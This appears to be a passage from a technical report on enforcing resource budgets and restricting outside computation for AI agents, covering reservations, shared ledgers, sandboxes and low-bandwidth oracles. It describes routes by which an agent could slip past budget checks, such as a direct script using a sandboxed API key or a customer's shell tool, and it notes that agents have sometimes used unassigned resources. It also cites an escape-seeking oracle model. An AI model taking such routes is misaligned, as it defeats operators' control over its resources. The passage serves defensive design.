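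Models also misjudge how much they still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at each step and asked the model to forecast how much more of the budget it would need or declare the task impossible. They tested five models in four environments, and underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Even so, stopping each run as soon as its model declared the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

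Newer models may keep to their budgets better, but even GPT-5 nano's 12.4% failure rate is far too high for a hard limit, so something outside the model has to enforce it.

### One budget for the whole team

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) attach an enforceable contract to each agent's job. The contract lists the input, the expected output, the permitted tools, the deadline, and the conditions for success and for stopping. It also sets several resource limits, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external costs. Reaching any one of these limits ends the contract.

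An agent that hands out work writes a contract for each helper. Budget conservation then requires, for every resource,

sum of the helpers' limits ≤ the parent's limit.

Tools and subagents can pass on part of their own limits under the same rule, and the parent's own use must come out of the same limit. Copies of an agent then share the original budget instead of each getting a new one, as contracts on Ethereum share gas.

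Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. If an agent has 100,000 tokens, reserves 10% and splits the rest equally among three subagents, each gets 30,000. If the first finishes after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 go back to the reserve, which then has 22,000 for a subagent that needs more.

One test of conservation used 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent searched the web, a second analysed the findings and a third wrote a report. The three shared 100,000 tokens, and the first could make at most six searches. Conservation held in every run, meaning that the agents' limits never added up to more than the total. This result was almost certain in advance, because the software checks the sum before it starts a helper agent.

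A team of agents can use more tokens than its budget allows even when the agents' individual limits add up correctly. In one run, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. The other two agents could have had limits of up to 60,000 between them. If they had used all of that, the team would have spent 116,000 tokens against combined limits of 100,000.

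### Reserving the maximum charge

An agent can go well past its limit because Ye and Tan's software checks the total between actions, and a model call's token use is known only after the call ends. An agent that has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens passes the check and can then make a call that takes 17,000. Anthropic's session budgets allow the same kind of overshoot.

Khan's software prevents this by reserving the most that a call could cost before sending it:

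maximum charge = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price.

The program that manages an agent's budget can reserve a maximum charge before each call to a tool or subagent. It subtracts this amount from the budget, or refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. When the call ends, the program returns the unspent part to the budget. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed the budget.

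Khan compared the reservation method with five existing tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Three of the tools limit the number of steps, and two add up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while the reservation method never did. These runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so they amount to one demonstration rather than 30 independent tests. The reservation method also stayed within the cap in 160 runs at various levels of randomness.

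The drawback is that reservations leave part of the budget unused. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times a call's actual cost. In a trial with the agent framework Rig, an agent with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the software refused the other 18. A task cost 0.18 cents on average, but the software reserved 5.6 times as much, or about 1.04 cents. Another reservation would have brought the total to 5.08 cents, over the cap, although the remaining money could have paid for about five more tasks. Having the provider count the input tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to every call.

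Reservation also requires a maximum that usage can't exceed. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. This exception is serious because many agents now run on reasoning models.

For other tools, a time limit can set the maximum cost. For example, a session budget missed the 24-hour GPU job. If the tool had to reserve the job's full price of about $670 before starting it, a $5 session cap would block the job. The tool's owner would have to set that price and make sure the job stops after 24 hours.

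### A budget that programs can't copy

Reserving money doesn't help if two subagents reserve the same money. In most programming languages, a budget is a number in memory that any part of a program can copy. Khan wrote the reservation software in Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the code owns each value. When one function passes a value to another, ownership moves with it unless the value's type allows copying. Khan's budget type doesn't allow copying, so a function that passes on a budget can't use that budget again.

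The type has three main operations:

- `spend` takes a budget and returns a smaller one, together with a receipt for the later refund.
- `split` takes a budget and returns two that add up to it.
- `merge` takes two budgets and returns their sum.

Each operation uses up the budget it takes. If a programmer gives one budget to two subagents, or keeps using a budget after splitting it, the compiler rejects the program. A program can still lose a budget by accident, but then it just spends less than it could have.

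To test what this prevents, Khan had three subagents each try to make one model call at the same time. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent. The estimate for each call was 31, and the actual cost was 23.

| How the subagents shared the budget | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Pool with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Fixed shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
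| Fixed shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Three subagents had a total budget of 60 units, and each needed 31 units for its call. Without a lock, each subagent read the balance as 60 and started its call before the others had recorded theirs. A lock lets only one subagent at a time check the pool and reserve from it. With the lock, the first subagent reserved 31 units, which left 29, too few for a second call. When the budget was split into fixed shares of 20 units, no subagent could start its call.

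Rust's compiler rejects direct translations of the first version. But a correctly locked Python counter never allowed overspending either, and for a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as the Rust software. Rust therefore protects against a programmer's mistake but doesn't make the cap itself stronger. This protection also applies only within a program. A subagent on another computer receives its budget in a message, which the sender can easily send twice. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust as its main language.

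### A shared pool or fixed shares?

In Khan's test, the locked pool wasted less than the fixed shares. It could have done better, since the 37 units left after the first call were enough for a second, but the other subagents gave up instead of waiting.

The difference grows when subagents need unequal amounts. Suppose four subagents have 100,000 tokens between them, and three need 10,000 each while the fourth needs 60,000. With equal shares of 25,000, the fourth fails while the others leave 45,000 tokens unused. With a pool, all four finish and 10,000 tokens remain. However, a single subagent caught in a retry loop can empty a pool before the others finish, while a fixed share limits the loss to 25,000 tokens. This protection matters because retries are the most common cause in Khan's catalogue.

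A pool must also be reachable by every subagent that spends from it. Suppose it has one unit left and a network fault cuts two subagents off from each other. If both may keep spending, both can spend the last unit, because neither can see what the other has spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that no protocol can avoid this. A subagent can safely spend a unit while cut off only if that unit already belongs to it alone.

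Ye and Tan's scheme is a compromise in which each helper gets a fixed share of the budget, and that share returns to a common reserve when the helper finishes. It works well as long as every agent can track which helpers have finished.

### When a reply never arrives

On a network, a coordinator can't always know that. Zhu and Wang describe a case where a user permits two paid actions and a coordinator gives workers A and B one unit each.

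1. B makes a payment and uses its unit.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits for a while, concludes that A has failed and takes its unit back.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original request goes through after all.

The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although the limits never added up to more than two.

Waiting longer in step 3 doesn't solve the problem, because no wait is long enough for the coordinator to tell whether a request never arrived or succeeded but its reply is late. A refund is safe if the request never arrived, but wrong if it succeeded.

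The remedy is to keep uncertain work on the account. Before A sends its request, it permanently records a reservation with the maximum charge and a unique key for the action. Once the request may have left, the unit counts as uncertain, and only three things can change that:

- The receiver confirms the action with a signed receipt. The account then records the actual charge and gets the rest of the reservation back.
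- The receiver proves that it never accepted the request and has blocked it from now on. The account then gets the whole reservation back.
- The operator gives up and writes the unit off for good.

At every moment, the account has to balance:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total issued.

After step 2 of the example, one unit is spent, one is uncertain and none is available, so B can't make its second payment. If A can't confirm that its request arrived, it can resend the request with the same key, and the receiver returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.

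The same accounting works when a reviewer receives work from two subagents. If both refer to the same 10,000 tokens, the reviewer has 10,000 tokens to use. A program that added the two references would wrongly give it 20,000.

This safety can make part of a budget unusable. If the receiver never answers, the unit stays uncertain or gets written off, even if no payment took place. A worker cut off from the network that has spent its share may have to refuse further work indefinitely.

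A program that stops waiting for a language model call or a background job doesn't necessarily stop the work. Khan notes that a provider may leave out the final token count when a customer cancels a reply halfway. The amount to refund from that call's reservation would then be a guess.

Zhu and Wang's guarantee depends on nine assumptions. Several require the receiver to recognise repeated keys, block outdated requests, keep every action within its maximum charge and issue truthful receipts. Each worker's records must also survive a crash, budgets must be impossible to forge, and the agent must be able to reach protected services only through the gateway that checks the budget. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol by exhaustively exploring small models of it and by crashing a pair of database programs at critical moments. Spending never exceeded the budget, but the tests involved no language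 models or commercial services, and an ordinary search engine or GPU cluster may well not meet the assumptions about receivers.

### One identifier for the whole run

To charge a call to the right budget, a service has to know which task the call belongs to. Many existing tools keep a budget for each API key, the password a program uses to identify itself to a provider. But a key doesn't identify a task, because hundreds of tasks may share it and a single task may use several keys. TokenOps, an open-source system from Microsoft, instead attaches a run identifier to every model call. The identifier stays with the task when one agent passes work to another, even over a network, and a shared ledger adds up the cost of all calls that carry it.

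The first version of TokenOps had a shared identifier but no shared ledger. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes with a budget of $2 for the run. Each process kept its own count from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Unix time limits fail in the same way when each child process starts a new count. Microsoft fixed the fault by moving the count into a shared ledger. Before the summarising agent makes a call, TokenOps now compares the most that call could cost with what the research agent has left.

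How strictly TokenOps enforces the budget depends on where it reads the count. In strict mode, it checks the ledger before every call, which requires a network request. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. This is faster, but two agents that call at nearly the same moment can both count the same money as available, as the subagents without a lock did in Khan's test.

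To keep a run from reaching its limit, TokenOps also switches the agent to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and prompts it to answer from what it has already found. In 27 test runs, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents without any control to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. TokenOps doesn't check whether answers are correct, so these figures don't show how much the savings reduced answer quality.

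Microsoft calculates a run's cost from the models' input and output tokens alone. TokenOps can shorten a tool's output before the model reads it, but the ledger omits other charges, such as a web search fee or an hour on a GPU. The same identifier could label those charges too if the search service or the cluster reported them to the ledger.

### A check on every path

All these methods work only if the agent cannot reach any resource without a budget check. On a single machine, the kernel does this checking, but an agent's operator has to build the equivalent across several companies' services.

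If an agent's sandbox contains a model provider's API key, the agent can bypass its budget by writing a script that calls the provider directly. The script needs no run identifier and makes no reservation, and Rust's compiler doesn't check it. The operator can prevent this by keeping the key in a gateway outside the sandbox and blocking other connections to the provider. The gateway then adds the identifier, reserves the maximum charge, forwards the request and records the result. To account for programs that run inside the sandbox, the operator can put the whole sandbox in a control group and charge its processor time to the same run.

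The check also has to cover what happens after a request is approved. A gateway can reserve 24 hours for a GPU job, but only the cluster can end the job after that time. A tool may also call other services with its own keys, and those calls don't pass through the gateway. To keep them within the budget, the tool has to either pass on the run identifier and a share of the budget or charge a price that covers all the work it triggers. `npm audit` does neither when it contacts its registry, so the registry's work stays outside the budget even if every call the agent makes goes through the gateway.

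## Can outside computation be restricted without measuring it?

An operator who can't measure outside work, such as the computation a registry does for `npm audit`, can still restrict it by cutting the agent off from a service or by limiting how much information the service may send back.

### One hour in a closed container

Anthropic's code-execution container, with its one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection, is an example of cutting the agent off. It also has only 5 GiB of disk space. Anthropic doesn't name the processor, but figures for common server chips are good enough for an estimate. The chipmaker AMD (2025) calculates a chip's peak speed as

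cores × clock speed × operations per cycle.

One core of AMD's EPYC 9655 runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and does up to 32 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle, so its peak is 83.2 billion FLOPs per second, or 3.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per hour. Chips can reach such speeds in practice on suitable arithmetic. A test in heise online's *AMD Epyc 9005 server CPU* measured 23.6 trillion FLOPs per second on two Intel chips with 128 cores each, about 92 billion per core.

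The model in this comparison is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists it with 49 billion active parameters, so it uses about 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that its GB200 system runs the model at more than 150 tokens per second for each user.

| Assumed speed of the container's core | FLOPs in an hour | Equivalent in model tokens | Time the model takes to write them |
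|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion FLOPs per second, as assumed earlier | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,800 | 12 seconds |
| 83.2 billion, AMD's peak | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3,100 | 20 seconds |
| 3,482 billion, with matrix instructions | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ | 128,000 | 14 minutes |

The last row is for Intel chips with instructions that multiply whole blocks of low-precision numbers at once. The figure is the peak for a single core, from *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)* (OmoriYu, 2025), and is 16 times what the same core can do with ordinary vector instructions. Only programs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication could get near it.

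When Claude calls tools from a script, each block of Python code, called a cell, also has to finish within 90 seconds. Variables persist between cells, so Claude can continue a long calculation in instalments. The newest version of the tool includes the limit in its description so that Claude can plan for it. The limit makes the agent use tokens on every instalment but doesn't cap the total computation. At AMD's peak, 90 seconds of work takes as much arithmetic as 76 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tokens. If each cell takes at least that many tokens to write and read, and nothing keeps running in the background, the container can't do more arithmetic than the model.

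The lack of a network connection limits the agent more than the slow processor does. For example, five GiB of memory could hold a compressed language model with a few billion parameters, but the agent has no way to download one.

### How other tools and stored files get around the container

The container limits only what runs inside it, and most agents have other tools as well.

| Outside work | With only a new container | What makes it possible again |
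|---|---|---|
| Long calculation | One core | More requests, each with its own container |
| Job on many GPUs | Blocked | A tool on the customer's machines |
| Search engine | Blocked | Anthropic's web search |
| Another model | Blocked | A customer's tool or Anthropic's advisor tool |
| Results of earlier tasks | Blocked | An old container or uploaded files |

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a developer can cap the number of searches with `max_uses` and restrict results to chosen websites. In Managed Agents, search is on by default and has no `max_uses` setting. Adding the current version of search also gives an agent a code container, even if the developer never asked for one, because the tool filters its results with code.

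Tools that the customer runs leave a larger gap. Code inside the container can call them despite having no internet connection, because Anthropic's servers pass the request to the customer's application. A short loop could start the 24-hour GPU job from the session-budget example many times. And if one of the customer's tools is a shell, the agent can use a second computer, with whatever processors, memory and network access the customer has given it. Agents have sometimes used resources beyond those assigned to them, so telling the model not to use the second computer isn't enough.

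A customer who keeps a container for its full 30 days has 720 hours of processor time. At AMD's peak rate, that is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, equivalent to 2.2 million DeepSeek-V4-Pro tokens. To use all 720 hours, the customer must keep sending requests, because Anthropic's servers save an idle container after about five minutes and restore it only for the next request.

The disk limits how much earlier work a container can hold. At 16 bytes per entry, 5 GiB holds about 336 million entries of Hellman's table for breaking ciphers. By Hellman's formula, a table of that size would barely speed up an attack on DES, which has 2⁵⁶ keys. Against a cipher with 2⁴⁰ keys, it would cut an attack from about a trillion steps to 11 million. The operator can prevent tasks from reusing earlier work in this way by starting each one in a new container, which is Anthropic's default.

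### Guessing the replies

When an agent needs a service whose computation the operator can't measure, the operator can limit the size of the replies. Suppose the replies an agent receives during a task total k bits, where one bit is a single yes or no. The service that sends them may have unlimited computing power.

Now suppose that a second agent runs exactly the same program without the helper. Whenever the first agent would receive a reply, the second flips coins and treats the result as the reply. In any given run, the helper's replies would have formed one particular string of k bits, and the coins produce that string with probability 2^(−k). When they do, the run continues exactly as it would have with the helper. Therefore

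success rate without help ≥ 2^(−k) × success rate with help.

In other words, the helper can multiply the success rate by at most 2^k, no matter how much it computes.

The agent may choose each question after seeing the earlier replies, because the coins still have to match only one string. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same count for a problem in statistics. An analyst who keeps testing ideas on the same data will eventually find a pattern that is only chance. If all the earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of results, so the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor.

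Cryptographers use the guessing argument for secret keys that partly leak. In *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions*, Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues let an attacker ask any questions about the key, as long as the answers total no more than a fixed number of bits. They note that nearly all cryptographic systems already withstand small leaks, because the attacker could have guessed the answers. If an attacker has a 2^(−128) chance of forging a signature, ten leaked bits raise that chance to at most 2^(−118).

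The table applies the bound to an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts without help.

| Total size of replies | Largest possible gain | Highest possible success rate with help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 times | 0.0002% |
| 5 bits | 32 times | 0.003% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 times | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | about a million times | 100% |
| 300 words | about 10⁴³³⁵ times | 100% |

Three hundred English words are about 1,800 characters, or 14,400 bits at the usual 8 bits each. Even at one bit per character, a low estimate of the information in English, the factor would be about 10⁵⁴². The bound is useless for replies this long, and most tool replies are at least this long.

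For short replies, the bound can't be made any tighter in general. Suppose a safe has 1,024 combinations and locks for good after one wrong attempt. An agent without help opens it once in 1,024 times, and ten bits from somebody who knows the combination make success certain. (Lin and Xu's random-oracle proof relies on the same kind of guessing.)

### What the bound assumes

The k bits have to cover everything the agent can learn from the helper, including from error messages and missing replies. If a service can answer after any of 1,024 distinguishable delays, the timing alone can carry ten bits. When replies vary in length, the safest method is to count all possible sequences of replies and use that number in place of 2^k.

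The helper must also affect the task only through its replies. This condition easily fails in a container, where the finished product is often a file. A customer's tool can send gigabytes to a script, which writes the file and prints "done" to the model. The model reads only that word, but the success of the task depends on all the data. The operator then has to count what enters the container rather than what the model reads.

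The bound depends on the coin-flipping agent's success rate. A low score in an ordinary test without tools doesn't establish that this rate is low, because a model may give up where the coin-flipping agent would guess. An evaluator can measure the rate without a helper. With a limit of ten bits, the evaluator runs the agent once with each of the 1,024 possible replies and averages the results.

The bound is only informative when success without help is rare. On a yes-or-no question, flipping a coin is right half the time, so the bound allows a success rate of 100% with just one bit of help. Hazay and colleagues similarly distinguish goals such as forging a signature, where a guess almost never works and the simple argument applies, from goals in which the attacker has to tell two possibilities apart. Many of these need a subtler proof, and for some, such as one-time encryption, the conclusion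 is false.

### Oracles with a list of permitted answers

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, unlike the oracles of complexity theory, which are imaginary devices. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose limiting the size of an oracle's answers to keep it from persuading people to release it. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible message would succeed. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a fixed list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the most extreme version, the only answers are "yes" and "no".

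A short list can still be useful. It might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle's operators could ask which share will do best over the next week. The list could also contain research projects. To judge the oracle's choice of project, the operators fund it and a random one from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better the chosen project did.

The design doesn't limit the oracle's computation, and the operators don't need to know how much it computes. The oracle could spend any amount of computation choosing from a list of 1,024 research projects and still send only ten bits. By the guessing bound, those bits can raise the chance of picking the single best project by a factor of at most 1,024, which could be an enormous improvement for the people who fund the projects.

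Several short answers can add up to a long one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half has only 32 possible values, but together they can form 1,024 messages, one of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into parts, where the operators can check each part before asking for the next. A limit on what an agent's tools return also has to cover the total, since 100 replies of 10 bits carry 1,000 bits.

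### Finding an answer and checking it

An agent that can check its own answers can replace the helper by running once with each possible reply and keeping the result that passes. Ten bits of help take at most 1,024 runs to replace, so the help is worth no more than a budget 1,024 times as large, plus the computation needed for the checks. If the agent can check each half of Armstrong and O'Rourke's ten-bit answer separately, it needs at most 32 tries for each half, or 64 in total.

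The bound on the budget grows as quickly as the bound on the success rate, and a one-line reply can replace an enormous amount of computation. Factoring is the standard example. Finding the two factors of RSA-896 took roughly 263,000 GPU-hours, but one core can check them by multiplying them in far less than a thousandth of a second. Each factor has 448 bits, or seven 64-bit words, so the schoolbook method takes 49 word multiplications and some additions.

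Somebody who knows the factors needs to send only half the bits of one, because a method known since 1996 can quickly calculate the rest. For RSA-896 that is 224 bits, or 56 hexadecimal digits. An agent in the one-core container could receive them, complete the factorisation and check the result. If the agent could receive only ten bits, it would still need at least about 257 GPU-hours of work, unless a faster method of factoring exists.

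This gap between finding and checking is central to the P versus NP problem, as Kalai (2018) points out in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Most theorists believe that NP is larger.

Checking matters because replies from outside may be wrong. In *Limitations of Quantum Advice and One-Way Communication*, Aaronson (2005) distinguishes advice, which a computer can trust, from a proof, which can be written for a specific question but has to be checked. A reply from another model is closer to a proof, since it answers the agent's own question and may contain mistakes.

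Many calculations have no check as simple as multiplying two factors. In *Delegating Computation* (2017, the full version of a 2008 paper), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum show how a weak computer can check a large class of them. They describe each calculation as a circuit with an input of length n. The circuit's size S is the total number of operations, and its depth d is the number of steps it takes if all operations that can run in parallel do so.

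The strong computer, called the prover, runs the whole circuit and sends the result. The weak computer, called the verifier, then works backwards from the result, one level at a time. At each level, it uses random questions to replace a claim about that level's values with a claim about the level below. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim itself. Apart from factors that depend on d and log S, the verifier's time grows only in proportion to n.

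An honest prover always passes. A false result has at most a one-half probability of passing one round of checking, however powerful the prover is, and a probability below one in a million of passing 20 independent rounds. The circuit must have a regular structure because the verifier runs too briefly to read all of it.

Suppose a server compares every pair among 10,000 records and counts the matches. The roughly 50 million comparisons can all happen at once, and adding up the results takes only 26 more levels. The verifier's work grows with the number of records instead of the number of pairs. If every step of a calculation depends on the one before, there are about as many levels as operations, and the method saves the verifier no work. The proof also shows only that the server ran the agreed calculation correctly, not that it was the right calculation for the task.

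The messages in such a proof count towards the k bits and are usually long enough to make the guessing bound useless. An operator who allows them gets reliable outside results but gives up the limit on how much those results can help.

### What restrictions cost

In a closed container, the security audit's check for known vulnerabilities would fail because `npm audit` needs access to its registry, although the search for `eval(` would run as before. A ten-bit limit would be little better, because ten bits could identify the most dangerous of 1,024 packages but could not carry the 2,800 tokens of output in the example. The operator could put a copy of the vulnerability database in the container before the task starts. That works without a connection, but the copy goes out of date, and somebody has to know in advance that the agent will need it.

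Restricting outside computation reduces performance more on some tasks than on others. Tight memory limits lowered agents' scores in Anthropic's experiment by only a few points, but most of the small orchestrator's exam score came from other models, so blocking access to them would have removed most of the system's ability.

Supporters of tight limits can reply that a well-defined task needs few tools, which is true of much everyday use. According to Anthropic, Claude normally does simple arithmetic, answers factual questions and translates without running code, and it doesn't need to search the web to analyse a text the user has supplied. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues for building reliable oracles for a single domain, such as mathematics, as a step towards safe oracles in general. It also warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in such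 an oracle to manipulate its user.

Limiting a tool to one subject doesn't limit its computation. A program that only factors numbers can occupy thousands of GPUs for days, so a mathematics tool also needs a limit on its time or hardware. For many tasks, nobody can list the necessary tools in advance. An agent that investigates a fault in unfamiliar software may discover only halfway through that it needs a particular package or database. The operator can start it in a closed container and open connections on request, but then somebody has to be available to judge each request while the agent waits.
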